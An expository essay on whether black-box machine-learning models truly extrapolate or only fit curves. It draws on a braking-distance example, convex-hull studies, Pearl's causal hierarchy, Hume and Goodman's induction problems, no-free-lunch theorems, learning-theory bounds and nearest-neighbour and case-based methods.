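# Do black-box learners extrapolate beyond their training data, or only fit curves?

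## What is the difference between extrapolating and fitting a curve?

Machine learning, which includes support vector machines, genetic programming and neural networks, produces programs that work out their own rules from examples. These programs often predict cases that were not among their examples, using patterns that no human can read, and researchers disagree about whether this is extrapolation. Some say it is, because the programs capture something about the process behind the examples and apply it to new cases. Others say the programs only fit curves, and that a curve fitted to the examples gives no grounds for predictions anywhere else.

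Take the points (0,0), (1,1), (2,4), (3,9) and (4,16). What is y at x = 10? If the law behind the points is y = x², the answer is 100. It helps to give the numbers a meaning, so let x be the speed of a car and y the distance it travels while braking to a stop, in units that make the law y = x². (Braking distance does grow roughly as the square of speed.)

### Learning a rule from five points

A learner is a procedure that takes a set of examples, the training set, and returns a trained model, which is a rule for predicting new cases. One very simple learner joins neighbouring points with straight lines and extends the last line indefinitely. Given the five points, its model predicts 6.5 at x = 2.5, where the law gives 6.25, and 58 at x = 10.

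Researchers usually judge a trained model on a test set of examples they kept out of training. Suppose they keep out (3,9) and train the line-joining learner on the other four points. The new bent line gives 10 at x = 3, an error of 1. A model generalises if it predicts correctly for cases outside its training set, and by this test the bent line generalises fairly well. But the test point lay between training points, so we can't use this result to judge how accurate the line is at x = 10.

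Real measurements also contain errors. Suppose the reading at x = 2 came out as 4.5 instead of 4. A polynomial with powers up to x⁴ can still pass through all five points exactly, but at x = 10 it gives 572.5. This is overfitting, in which a curve matches errors in the training data so closely that its predictions elsewhere get worse. A learner restricted to curves of the form y = ax² can't pass through all the points. Its least-squares fit has a ≈ 1.006 and gives 100.6 at x = 10. It predicts better because of its inductive bias, the assumptions that make a learner prefer one rule over others that fit equally well, and because the assumption is true in this case.

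Most trained models are harder to understand than a formula such as y = ax². In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) trained a small neural network to reproduce a hilly surface. Even that network had 697 adjustable numbers, and large networks have billions. Such a model is called a black box because people can check its predictions but cannot readily follow how it produces them.

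### Four kinds of new case

A new case may come from the same source as the training data, such as another run of the same car on the same dry road. It may lie outside the range of the training inputs, such as the same car at speed 10. It may come from a different source, such as another car or the same road in the rain. This is called distribution shift, meaning that the process behind the new cases differs from the process behind the training data. The new case may also be a different type of data, such as a sound recording of the tyres instead of a speed. If rain doubles the braking distance, the formula y = x² and the bent line perform as follows.

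| New case | True distance | Formula y = x² | Bent line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same car, dry road, speed 2.5 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 6.5 |
| Same car, dry road, speed 10 | 100 | 100 | 58 |
| Same car, wet road, speed 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Recording of the tyres, speed unknown | depends on the run | no answer | no answer |

The formula extrapolates to speed 10 but not to the wet road, where it fails even at a speed of 2, well within the training range. The bent line would be just as accurate for a second car of the same make, which is a new source, but would still fail at speed 10.

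The kinds can also overlap. If the five training speeds were random draws from everyday driving, a sixth draw would fall outside their range one time in three, because each of the six is equally likely to be the lowest or the highest. Yousefzadeh and Cao (2022) point out in *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* that recent papers often reserve the word "extrapolation" for a change of task, such as giving liver scans to a model that learned to recognise everyday objects. A claim that a learner extrapolates therefore means little unless we know which kind of new case it concerns.

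### Inside and outside the convex hull

With a single input such as speed, extrapolation means predicting at values outside the range of the training data. With several inputs, the usual definition replaces the range with the convex hull of the training inputs, which is the set of all their weighted averages, where no weight is negative and the weights sum to 1. Prediction inside the hull is interpolation, and prediction outside it is extrapolation.

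In one dimension the hull is a line segment, which for the five points runs from 0 to 4. The input 2.5 is inside because it is half of 2 plus half of 3, while 10 is outside because no weighted average of numbers up to 4 can reach it. In two dimensions the hull has the outline of a rubber band stretched around pins in a board. If each car has a load as well as a speed, and the training inputs are (0,0), (4,0) and (0,4), the hull is a triangle. The input (1,1) lies inside it and (3,3) lies outside, even though 3 is an ordinary value for both speed and load, because the training set has no car that is both fast and heavily loaded. If every training car were empty, the hull would be a line segment, and any loaded car would lie off to the side of it. Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, treats this last case as a separate problem, "hyperpolation", because the new input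 differs in a direction along which the training inputs never vary.

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) concluded that above about 100 dimensions, a new case from the same source almost never falls inside the hull of the training data. The argument starts from a 1988 theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost surely lands inside the hull of N earlier points if N is above roughly 2^(d/2)/d, and almost surely outside if N is below it. At d = 100 that threshold is about 11 trillion points. It is so high because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional solid lies close to its surface. The outermost 5 per cent of the radius holds 5 per cent of a line segment but more than 99 per cent of a 100-dimensional ball, so nearly every new point lands near the edge,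 where the hull of a finite sample does not reach. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already drawn the same conclusion.

Balestriero and his co-authors then studied three standard image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (tiny colour photographs) and ImageNet (larger photographs). Each pixel value counts as one dimension, so even an MNIST digit has 784. They cut out central patches of increasing size, or shrank the whole image, and checked what share of the test images fell inside the hull of the training images. The share dropped exponentially with the number of dimensions and was negligible long before the patches reached full size.

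Balestriero and colleagues tested whether a neural network re-describes images in a way that brings them back inside the hull. They used a network already trained on ImageNet, which describes each image by 512 numbers. When they looked at 10 of those numbers, chosen at random, between 90 and 95 per cent of test images were inside the hull. With 30 numbers, the figure was 14 per cent for MNIST, 1 per cent for ImageNet and zero for CIFAR. Because such models are still accurate, they concluded that whether an image is inside the hull doesn't indicate how well a model generalises.

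This makes every image classifier an extrapolator, but it does not refute the charge that classifiers only fit curves. A program that merely copies the label of the most similar training photograph also works outside the hull on practically every test image, and nobody would credit it with understanding. Whether a case counts as extrapolation also depends on how the input is written down. Suppose the learner receives each speed together with its square, so that the training inputs become the pairs (0,0), (1,1), (2,4), (3,9) and (4,16). The speed 2.5 is now the pair (2.5, 6.25). The lower edge of the hull runs straight from (2,4) to (3,9) and passes above that pair, at 6.5, so a case that was interpolation has become extrapolation. The car has not changed, and the problem is now easier because the answer is one of the inputs.

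In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) applied this method in the opposite direction. The networks describe each MNIST or CIFAR-10 image by 128 numbers just before they classify it. A second network compressed those numbers and reconstructed them, and four or eight numbers were enough to keep the classifier's accuracy. In that smaller space, almost all test images lay inside the hull. With sixteen numbers only about half did, which made it possible to compare hull membership with distance to the nearest training example, and distance predicted errors more reliably. Images just outside the hull but close to a training image were usually classified correctly, which was not true of images inside the hull but far from any training image. Freeborn thinks both camps are probably right, each about its own space. Either way, I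 find their measurements compatible and see disagreement only about what to call them.

Yousefzadeh has argued in several papers that the hull is informative if one also measures how far outside it a case lies. In *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021), every CIFAR-10 test image fell outside, but only by about 27 per cent of the hull's diameter. The hull is more useful for tables of records, where some cases fall inside it and others outside. Yousefzadeh and Cao found that 52 per cent of test cases fell outside it in a census data set for predicting income. In two data sets with 23 features each, the figures were 54 per cent for financial-risk records and about 15 per cent for more than a million health records of American veterans. They then compared cases outside the hull with the nearest point on it. One veteran had a kidney-filtration rate of 5, which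 means grave kidney disease, while the nearest point had a rate of 88. A doctor would want to know that before relying on the prediction. However, these case studies don't measure how often the predictions are wrong.

### The charge of mere curve-fitting

Black-box learners do, literally, only fit curves. Freeborn explains that a neural network built from the most common kind of unit computes a surface made of flat pieces, and that everything it learns goes into the shape of that surface. But Kepler fitted a curve too. Tycho Brahe had accurate records of where Mars had been and could fill in the gaps between them, whereas Kepler could derive the positions from an ellipse with the sun at one focus. "Mere" curve-fitting, the kind that counts as a criticism, is choosing a function because it passes close to the data, without claiming that it describes what produced them.

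Curves other than x² also fit the five points perfectly. For any number c, the term c·x(x−1)(x−2)(x−3)(x−4) is zero at every training input, so adding it to x² doesn't change the fit. With c = 0.001, the new curve differs from x² by less than 0.004 anywhere between 0 and 4, yet at x = 10 it gives about 130 instead of 100. In *Over-parameterization*, Yousefzadeh (2022) states a similar general result for classifiers, that a sufficiently flexible model can keep its behaviour inside the hull practically fixed while its behaviour outside varies in infinitely many ways. The behaviour outside depends on the learner's inductive bias, and how to justify trusting one bias over another is the philosophical problem of induction. Mathematicians are still working out how far from the data the right assumptions allow a model to predict. *Into the danger zone* (2026) examines which assumptions about the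 target function make stable extrapolation possible, and finds cases in which having many dimensions helps because the function grows smoother in the later ones.

The best-known version of the charge comes from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who won the Turing Award largely for his work on reasoning with probabilities. In Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018), he said, "All the impressive achievements of deep learning amount to just curve fitting." He added that he was very impressed, because nobody had expected curve fitting to solve so many problems.

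Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, makes the distinction technical by sorting questions into three levels. Questions of association are about what we can infer from one observation about another. Questions of intervention are about what will happen if we act, and counterfactual questions are about what would have happened had we acted differently. Information from one level is not enough to answer questions at a higher one. His example of an intervention is doubling a price. Suppose a shop has always raised its prices when demand was high. Its records then show high prices alongside high sales, and a curve fitted to them predicts sales well as long as the shop keeps setting prices this way. If the manager doubles the price on a quiet day, the curve wrongly predicts high sales, even if the shop has charged that price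 many times before.

A trained model could give 100 at x = 10 and still be a curve-fitter in Pearl's sense, because his complaint is not about whether a model can predict outside the range of its data. The equation y = x² can also be written x = √y, and both fit the data, but stopping distance doesn't influence speed, since better brakes shorten the distance without slowing the car down. A learner can't work out the direction of influence from the five points alone. Pearl also rejects the objection that machine learning does more than fit because it guards against overfitting. He replies that this goal makes no difference as long as the system optimises some property of the observed data and refers to nothing beyond them.

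Language models led Pearl to revise part of this view. He told Mackenzie (2023), in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, that he had overlooked the possibility that text can contain causal information, which a program may pick up without experiencing the events. He conceded that the barrier between the levels no longer holds when the data are text. He still maintained that the ChatGPT of that year had no causal model of its own. He said it could be guided through a puzzle about a firing squad but would have to start from scratch on an inoculation problem with the same causal structure.

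It would be evidence of mere curve-fitting if models trained from different random starting points agreed between 0 and 4 but disagreed widely at 10, because the data would not have determined the answer at 10. Errors that grow steadily with distance from the nearest training example, as Bonnasse-Gahot measured, are also evidence of curve-fitting. A single correct answer at 10 could be luck, but correct answers at 10, 50 and 1,000 would be evidence of extrapolation if the experimenter picked those inputs after training.

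None of that would persuade Pearl, who would need an experiment that changes something nobody changes in the training data, such as the brakes or the shop's pricing habit, and checks whether the prediction changes correctly with it. For language models, his own example can be used as the test. If a model solves the firing-squad puzzle and then solves the inoculation problem without further help, it has carried over a structure and not just the wording. The experimenter has to write a new second problem, because a published one may already be in the training set.

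## What can justify a prediction about cases not yet seen?

The five braking readings are compatible with any stopping distance at speed 10. As we saw, adding a multiple of the product P = x(x−1)(x−2)(x−3)(x−4) to x² doesn't change the fit. At x = 10 the product is 30,240, so the curve y = x² + c·P gives any chosen answer A there if c = (A − 100)/30,240. With c at about −0.0033, the curve predicts that a car at speed 10 stops in almost no distance, yet between speeds 0 and 4 it stays within about 0.012 of x². With c at about 0.03, it predicts a distance of roughly 1,000. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the data don't determine which rule is true. More readings don't remove it, because a product with more factors can be zero at all of them too.

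Physics supports 100, because a car's energy of motion grows with the square of its speed and steady braking removes the same amount of energy on every metre of road. But physicists learned this from a finite number of observations, and infinitely many other laws fit those observations equally well.

### Hume's problem and Goodman's "grue"

David Hume asked in 1739 what reason anyone has to expect unobserved cases to resemble observed ones. Logic alone can't provide one, since a car could obey x² up to speed 4 and some other law above it without contradiction. An appeal to experience is circular, because the past success of smooth laws supports the next prediction only if the future resembles the past, which is what needs to be justified.

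In 1954 the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that assuming the future will resemble the past is not enough to determine a prediction. He called an object "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the rules "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well. But the first rule predicts that emeralds first examined after the date will be green, and the second predicts that they will be blue.

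The date in the definition of "grue" is not a good reason to reject it, because someone who grew up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" would need a date to define "green". The braking data can be redescribed in the same way, using an adjusted distance w = y + 0.0033·P. The curve that predicts almost no stopping distance at speed 10 then has the formula w = x², while the ordinary law becomes w = x² + 0.0033·P. Which law is simpler therefore depends on whether we describe the data with y or w. Goodman preferred terms with a long record of use in earlier predictions, but that record is more past experience, so Hume's question applies to it as well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, take from Goodman the point that even a guarantee that induction works would not tell us how to do it, because past data always contain several patterns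 to extend.

One could instead find a pattern in part of the data and test it on the rest. Wolpert (1990), in *A Mathematical Theory of Generalization*, imagined a surface with height 1 along 36 rays from a centre, one every 10 degrees, and height 0 everywhere else. The training points lie among the first 35 rays, and the learner must predict the height on the last one. Wolpert expected the usual learners of the time to miss the pattern and a person to answer 1. The person would trust the repeating pattern because finding it in some of the training points lets them correctly predict the others.

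This check rules out many patterns, but it can't distinguish between the rival braking laws. Whether we fit y = a·x² or y = a·(x² − 0.0033·P) to any four of the five points, the fitted law predicts the fifth exactly.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

In the 1990s Wolpert proved the no-free-lunch theorems, which put Hume's doubt into mathematical form. Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate them with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Suppose a learner has data on six kinds, all of them bad, and must predict whether each of the other two is good or bad. There are four possibilities for those two, and the table counts the errors that three learners make in each.

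| Truth about the two untasted kinds | Learner predicts bad, bad | Learner predicts good, good | Learner predicts bad, good |
|---|---|---|---|
| bad, bad | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| bad, good | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| good, bad | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| good, good | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every learner averages one error in two predictions, the same as a coin toss. With three untasted kinds there are eight possibilities. Any set of predictions makes no errors in one of them, one error in three of them, two errors in another three and three errors in the last, so on average half the predictions are again wrong. Wolpert showed that the result also holds when the labels are partly random, and concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Using cross-validation to choose the learner that does best on held-back data would then have no more justification in advance than choosing the one that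 does worst.

The averages depend on Wolpert's choices to count errors only on cases outside the training set and to give every possible labelling the same probability. Equal probability means that the tasted bowls carry no information about the untasted ones. After six bad bowls, or six million, the next is still equally likely to be good or bad. According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, Rao and colleagues objected in 1995 that this describes a universe in which learning is impossible, so it is no surprise that all learners do equally badly there.

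Wolpert replied that a non-uniform distribution over labellings could favour one learner, but another could favour its rival, and he put the burden of proof on anyone who trusts a particular learner. Sterkenburg and Grünwald put the burden on Wolpert, because he introduced the uniform distribution. They doubt that it makes sense to speak of the universe drawing learning problems at random, and see even less reason to think that it draws them with equal probability.

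They do accept a weaker result that needs no averaging. Any learner that works from data alone will fail in some situation where another learner succeeds. In the oatmeal case, a learner that predicts "bad, bad" fails when the truth is "good, good". So every learner needs an inductive bias, and no bias suits every situation.

### Justification relative to a model

An inductive bias can limit the learner to certain rules, such as curves of the form y = a·x², or lead it to prefer some rules among many. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that the no-free-lunch theorems misdescribe many standard learners by treating them as procedures that take in only data. These learners also take in a model, here meaning a class of candidate rules that the user chooses. The bias comes from the user's choice of model, and we can ask whether the learner uses that model well.

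Empirical risk minimisation picks the candidate with the fewest errors on the training set. If there are N candidates and n training examples, its expected error rate exceeds that of the best candidate by at most √(ln N / 2n), where ln is the natural logarithm. With 1,000 candidates and 1,000 examples, this bound is 5.9 percentage points. Increasing the number of candidates to a million raises it to only 8.3. The opposite method, which picks the candidate with the most training errors, has an expected error rate within the same bound of the worst candidate's. So relative to the same class of candidates, empirical risk minimisation is provably better than its opposite. A similar result favours cross-validation over its opposite.

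These results assume that the training examples and the new cases come from the same source. They also don't establish whether any of the candidates is good. Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw on the philosophers Elliott Sober and Samir Okasha, who argue that Hume was wrong to look for one principle, the uniformity of nature, behind all induction. Every inference needs some assumption, but not necessarily the same one. The braking prediction depends on how brakes and tyres work at higher speeds, and the oatmeal prediction doesn't. Engineers can investigate an assumption about tyres, but nobody knows how to test whether nature in general is uniform.

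However, an investigation of tyres relies on further assumptions, which rely on others in turn. Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that a full justification of a learner's conclusions leads back to Hume's original problem. Their argument gives us grounds for preferring one learner to another only once we have chosen a model, so it gives someone who doubts that y = a·x² is the right model no reason to predict 100 at speed 10.

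### A guarantee for new cases from the same source

Statistical learning theory, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis began in the Soviet Union in the 1960s, extends such guarantees to infinite classes of rules. It assumes that the examples and the new cases are independent and identically distributed, meaning that they all come from one unchanging source and none affects another, but it assumes nothing else about the source.

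For a single rule chosen in advance, the error rate on a large training set will probably be close to the true error rate. A learner, however, chooses its rule after seeing the data, and with enough candidates one of them will fit by luck. If 1,000 people each toss a coin ten times, about one of them should get ten heads. The learner therefore needs to choose from a class of rules that is not too flexible.

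Vapnik and Chervonenkis measured flexibility by shattering. A class of rules shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling the points with two labels, some rule in the class produces that labelling. The VC dimension of the class is the size of the largest set it can shatter. For example, we might predict from a car's speed and load whether it will stop before a wall, using rules that divide the speed-load plane with a straight line. Three points that don't lie on one line have eight possible labellings, and a straight line can produce each of them. Straight lines can't shatter any set of four points. If the points are the corners of a square, for instance, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. The VC dimension of these rules is therefore 3.

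The number of adjustable constants in a formula is not a reliable guide to this flexibility. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, repeats the standard example of the curves sin(αx), which have one adjustable constant, α, but an infinite VC dimension. The field's central theorem is that a learner can have a guarantee of this kind, whatever the source of the data, if and only if its class has a finite VC dimension.

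Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give a bound that includes a standard one as a special case:

error(ĥ) ≤ error(h*) + 4·√((2d·ln(2(m+1)) + 2·ln(8/δ)) / m)

Here ĥ and h* are the rules in the class with the fewest training errors and the lowest true error rate, respectively. The number of training examples is m, the VC dimension is d, and δ is the chance we accept of the bound failing because the training set was unrepresentative. For the straight-line rules d is 3. If δ is 0.05, a million examples guarantee that the true error rate of ĥ is within 4 percentage points of the best line's. With 10,000 examples the margin is 33 points, and with 1,000 it is 94, which is practically no guarantee. Real learners usually need far fewer examples, because the bound has to hold for the worst possible source. Sterkenburg adds that the theory seems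 unable to explain why deep neural networks generalise as well as they do.

The guarantee has other limits besides being loose. The best straight line may itself be wrong about many cars, and we can't use the theory to work out which class contains a better rule. The 95 per cent probability also applies to the method before anyone draws the data, not to the particular rule it produces.

Most importantly for extrapolation, the bound covers only new cases from the same source, and only on average. If the training cars never exceed speed 4 because the source contains no faster ones, the bound doesn't apply to speed 10. If one car in a hundred travels at speed 10, a rule can be wrong about all of them and lose only one percentage point of accuracy.

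### When the source changes

Another bound from Ben-David and colleagues concerns a learner that trains on one source and predicts cases from another. For any rule h in a class of VC dimension d, with probability at least 1 − δ,

new error(h) ≤ old error(h) + ½·D + 4·√((2d·ln(2m′) + ln(2/δ)) / m′) + λ

| Term | Meaning | Data needed to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| old error(h) | share of cases from the old source that h gets wrong | labelled examples from the old source |
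| ½·D | how differently the inputs from the two sources are distributed, as far as rules in the class can detect | unlabelled inputs from both sources |
| square root | allowance for measuring D on only m′ inputs from each source | none beyond d, m′ and δ |
| λ | lowest total of old error and new error that any single rule in the class achieves | labelled examples from both sources |

Any two rules in the class disagree on some fraction of inputs from the old source and some fraction from the new one. D is twice the largest difference between those two fractions over all pairs of rules. D is hard to compute, so Ben-David and colleagues approximated it by training a classifier to tell which source an input came from. The worse the classifier does, the more alike the inputs from the two sources are.

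Estimating λ requires labelled data from the new source, and Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough of it would not need the old source. *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* (2015) describes bounds that share this structure and also contain a term nobody can estimate without labels from the new source. *PAC-Bayesian Domain Adaptation Bounds for Multiclass Learners* (2022) still lists the estimation of λ as an under-studied problem. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) reports an example in which the error on the old source and the measured difference between the inputs are both small, but the rule still does badly on the new source.

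A wet road produces such a case. Suppose a wall stands 8 units ahead, speeds are spread evenly between 0 and 4, and the class contains every rule of the form "the car stops in time if its speed is below t". On a dry road the stopping distance is the square of the speed, so the right threshold is about 2.83. If rain doubles the stopping distance, the right threshold drops to 2. A learner with plenty of dry-road data finds 2.83 and makes no errors there. Speeds on the wet road have the same distribution, so D is zero, but the rule is wrong for every wet-road speed between 2 and 2.83, which is 21 per cent of runs. No threshold has a lower total error across the two roads, so λ is also 21 per cent. The whole error therefore comes from λ, the one term that can't be estimated from a record of speeds.

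The bound is no more helpful for extrapolation outside the training range. Suppose the road stays dry but all the new cars travel at speeds between 4 and 10. The learned threshold is still right for every car, and λ is zero. But a rule with threshold 0 and a rule with threshold 4 disagree about every old car and no new one, so D is 2, and the bound allows an error rate of 100 per cent. The predictions are correct because the same braking law holds in both speed ranges, but this theory doesn't take that into account.

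Ben-David and colleagues tested their theory by training classifiers to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews of one kind of product, then applying them to clothing reviews. They treated λ as negligible, reasoning that words of praise and complaint mean much the same for any product. The classifiers made more errors when the training reviews were less like clothing reviews, as the theory predicts. For books and DVDs, however, the estimated distance alone was above one half, so the bound could not guarantee better results than a coin toss. In this experiment, the theory helped to compare sources but did not predict the actual error rate.

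### Why simpler curves may predict better

Scientists often prefer the simpler of two curves that fit about equally well. The philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober argued in 1994 that a result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike explains why this can improve predictions. Akaike's criterion scores a family of curves by taking the log-likelihood of its best-fitting member, which measures how probable that curve makes the data, and subtracting the number of adjustable constants. The subtraction is necessary because each adjustable constant lets the curve fit some of the measurement error. Under certain conditions, the score estimates without systematic error how well the fitted curve will predict new data from the same process.

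Suppose a typical measurement error is 0.5 in the readings where the distance at x = 2 came out as 4.5. For the best curve of the form y = a·x², the squared misses add up to 0.239. Leaving out a part that is the same for both families, its log-likelihood is −0.239/(2 × 0.5²) = −0.48. It has one adjustable constant, so it scores −1.48. The polynomial through all five points has no misses but five adjustable constants, so it scores −5 and loses. If a typical error were only 0.1, the simple curve would score −12.9 and the polynomial would win, because a miss of almost half a unit would be too large to be explained by measurement error.

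Christopher Hitchcock and Sober applied this idea in 2004 to the old question of whether a theory deserves more credit for predicting data than for accommodating data already known. Suppose one scientist fits a theory to all the data, while another fits a theory to part of the data and then predicts the rest. Hitchcock and Sober argued that successful prediction is evidence that the second scientist didn't overfit. If we can check both theories for overfitting directly, it no longer matters whether a theory predicted the data or was fitted to them. By this reasoning, a test set matters most for a black box, because people can't easily inspect its rule for overfitting.

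Neither argument gives a reason to prefer one of the rival braking laws. The family y = a·(x² − 0.0033·P) also has one adjustable constant, fits the readings exactly as well as y = a·x², and gets the same score, but it predicts a stopping distance of almost zero at speed 10. Sterkenburg makes the general point that learning theory favours small classes of rules, not simple individual rules, and a small class can consist entirely of strange ones. He defends a qualified preference for simplicity, arguing that we should make the class as small as our prior knowledge allows, because a smaller class gives a better guarantee of finding its best rule. Akaike's result is also about new data from the same process and range of inputs. Forster himself wrote in 2000 that extrapolation errors differ from errors in estimating constants, and that the standard criteria mainly deal with the latter.

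The philosopher Kevin Kelly rejects such arguments for another reason. According to Sterkenburg, he objects that they concern passive prediction, whereas people act on their beliefs and may thereby change the source of the data. Drivers who trust a braking rule, for example, may start to drive faster. Kelly instead defends simplicity by arguing that starting from the simplest theory compatible with the data limits how often an inquirer has to change theories on the way to the truth. *Machine Learning, Statistical Inference and Induction* (1999), an online notebook still being updated, calls Kelly's work the only justification of simplicity its author knows of that doesn't beg the question, change the subject or make massive assumptions about the world. But Kelly's defence gives no assurance that the next prediction will be right.

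### Learning theory as a reply to Hume

Gilbert Harman and Sanjeev Kulkarni offered statistical learning theory as one reply to Hume in their 2007 book *Reliable Reasoning*. They treat the problem of induction as the question of whether inductive methods are reliable, and point out that mathematics can partly answer it without relying on past experience. If a class of rules has finite VC dimension, the rule with the fewest training errors will, given enough data, almost certainly predict nearly as well as the best rule in the class, whatever probability distribution the data come from.

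Structural risk minimisation works through a series of increasingly flexible classes of rules and weighs each rule's fit to the data against the flexibility of its class. With suitable classes, its error rate approaches the lowest that any rule could achieve as the number of examples grows. However, nobody can calculate in advance how many examples will be enough for every possible source of data.

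Harman, Kulkarni and colleagues (2009) debated the book in *Special Issue III* of the journal Abstracta. The statistician Glenn Shafer attacked the assumption that the data come from an unchanging source, citing a 1703 exchange between Jacob Bernoulli and Leibniz. Bernoulli wrote that if young people outlived old ones in 1,000 of 1,500 observed pairs, one could safely conclude that this outcome was twice as probable as the reverse. Leibniz replied that new diseases might appear, and that no number of recorded deaths limits what nature may do next. Shafer added that the data sets used to compare learners often fail tests of the assumption, so researchers shuffle the examples first.

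The philosopher Michael Strevens objected that the theory justifies methods but not the beliefs they produce. A passenger about to board a plane wants good reason to think that the present theory of aerodynamics is accurate, but gets only an assurance that the method behind it will eventually produce an accurate theory. Paul Thagard, also a philosopher, argued that reliability is not the only aim of induction, since people also want to understand why things happen.

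Harman and Kulkarni replied that they had never meant to give a complete theory of induction, only the part that allows mathematical proof. They told Strevens that the training data, together with the features of a new case, do support a particular prediction about that case. They told Shafer that the theory works well enough if conditions change slowly. That is a reasonable defence of using the theory to read handwritten postcodes, their example, but it doesn't answer Leibniz, because past data can't show that conditions will keep changing slowly.

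Shafer argued that methods such as support vector machines succeed even when the source changes, as long as the relation between the inputs and what we want to predict stays fairly stable. The inputs themselves may vary. The prediction of 100 at speed 10 likewise depends on the assumption that the relation between speed and stopping distance is the same at 10 as it was between 0 and 4.

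## How do nearest-neighbour and case-based methods handle a new case?

A nearest-neighbour method stores its training examples and predicts a new case from the ones most like it. It assumes only that similar inputs have similar outputs, so it can predict braking, for example, without a law of braking. Case-based reasoning also starts from a similar past case, but then changes the old solution to fit the new problem. The two methods often agree on cases near the stored examples, but for cases far from them, the prediction depends almost entirely on what the method does after finding the nearest case.

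### Averaging the nearest examples

The k-nearest-neighbour algorithm measures the distance from the new input to every stored input, picks the k closest and averages their outputs. If the outputs are labels, it returns the most common one instead. The user chooses k and the measure of distance, and those choices are the method's inductive bias.

For the five braking readings, the distance between two cases is the difference in their speeds. With k = 1, the prediction at speed 10 is 16, copied from the reading at speed 4. With k = 3 it is (16 + 9 + 4)/3, or about 9.7, and with all five readings it is 6. Weighting the three nearest readings by the inverse of their distance raises the k = 3 prediction only to about 10.2. No setting can give more than 16, because an average without negative weights can't exceed the largest number in it.

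Locally weighted regression, which William Cleveland described in 1979, fits a straight line to the nearby examples, giving less weight to the more distant ones. If only the two nearest readings count, the line runs through (3,9) and (4,16) with a slope of 7, and at speed 10 it gives 16 + 7·6 = 58. This equals a weighted sum of the stored outputs, 7·16 − 6·9. The weights still sum to 1, but one is negative, so the prediction can exceed 16. A local curve with a squared term does even better on these data.

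| Method | Speed 3.4 (law gives 11.56) | Speed 10 (law gives 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest reading | 9 | 16 |
| Average of three nearest | 9.67 | 9.67 |
| Straight line through two nearest | 11.8 | 58 |
| Curve with squared term through three nearest | 11.56 | 100 |

The average of three gives the same answer at both speeds because the same three readings are nearest to each.

Predicting beyond the stored values can magnify errors in the readings. With the faulty reading of 4.5 at speed 2, the average of three at speed 10 changes by less than 0.2, while the local curve's prediction rises from 100 to 110.5, a change 21 times the size of the error.

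### How many examples do nearest neighbours need?

In 1967 Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved that, given unlimited examples from the same source as the new cases, copying the label of the single nearest neighbour has at most twice the error rate of the best possible rule. Suppose cars with a certain speed and load stop before a wall 90 per cent of the time. The best rule predicts that they will stop and is wrong 10 per cent of the time. With unlimited examples, the nearest neighbour has practically the same speed and load, so it too had a 90 per cent chance of stopping. Copying its label is wrong whenever one of the two cars stops and the other doesn't, which happens with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18 per cent. In general, if the best possible error for such cars is r, copying has an error of 2r(1 − r), which is never more than 2r.

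Charles Stone showed in 1977 that a vote among k neighbours approaches the best possible error rate if k grows with the number of examples, but more slowly. The method assumes little, but this result depends on the neighbours coming arbitrarily close to the new case. If the source contains no cars faster than 4, the nearest neighbour of a car at speed 10 remains at least 6 units away no matter how many readings we collect.

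Even within the training range, close neighbours can be rare when there are many features. Suppose each feature runs from 0 to 1 and we want a stored example in every cell of width 0.1. One feature requires 10 examples, two require 100 and ten require 10 billion. To halve the typical distance to the nearest neighbour with d features, we need 2^d times as many examples, or about a million times as many when d is 20.

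Distances also become less informative as the number of features grows. For pairs of random points with a single feature, the standard deviation of the distance is about 70 per cent of the average. With 1,000 independent features it is only about 2 per cent, so the nearest example is hardly closer than the farthest.

Real features are rarely independent. Bonnasse-Gahot found that a few numbers per image can be enough, and neighbours can be close in a space with so few dimensions. But someone has to find the right numbers first. If each braking record also included a paint code between 0 and 100, the nearest record to a new car would usually be one with a similar paint code.

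### Adapting a past case

Agnar Aamodt and Enric Plaza summarised case-based reasoning in 1994 as a cycle of four steps: retrieve, reuse, revise and retain. CHEF, a program that Kristian Hammond wrote in the 1980s to plan Chinese recipes, went through all four. When a user requested a stir-fry with beef and broccoli, CHEF retrieved a stored recipe for beef with green beans and reused it, replacing the beans with broccoli. A simulation predicted that water from the frying beef would make the broccoli soggy, so CHEF revised the plan to fry the two separately. It then retained the new recipe along with the problem it solved, which helped it avoid soggy vegetables in later dishes.

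A nearest-neighbour method would have returned the green-bean recipe unchanged. To adapt it, CHEF needed general knowledge about which ingredients can replace each other and what water does to a crisp vegetable.

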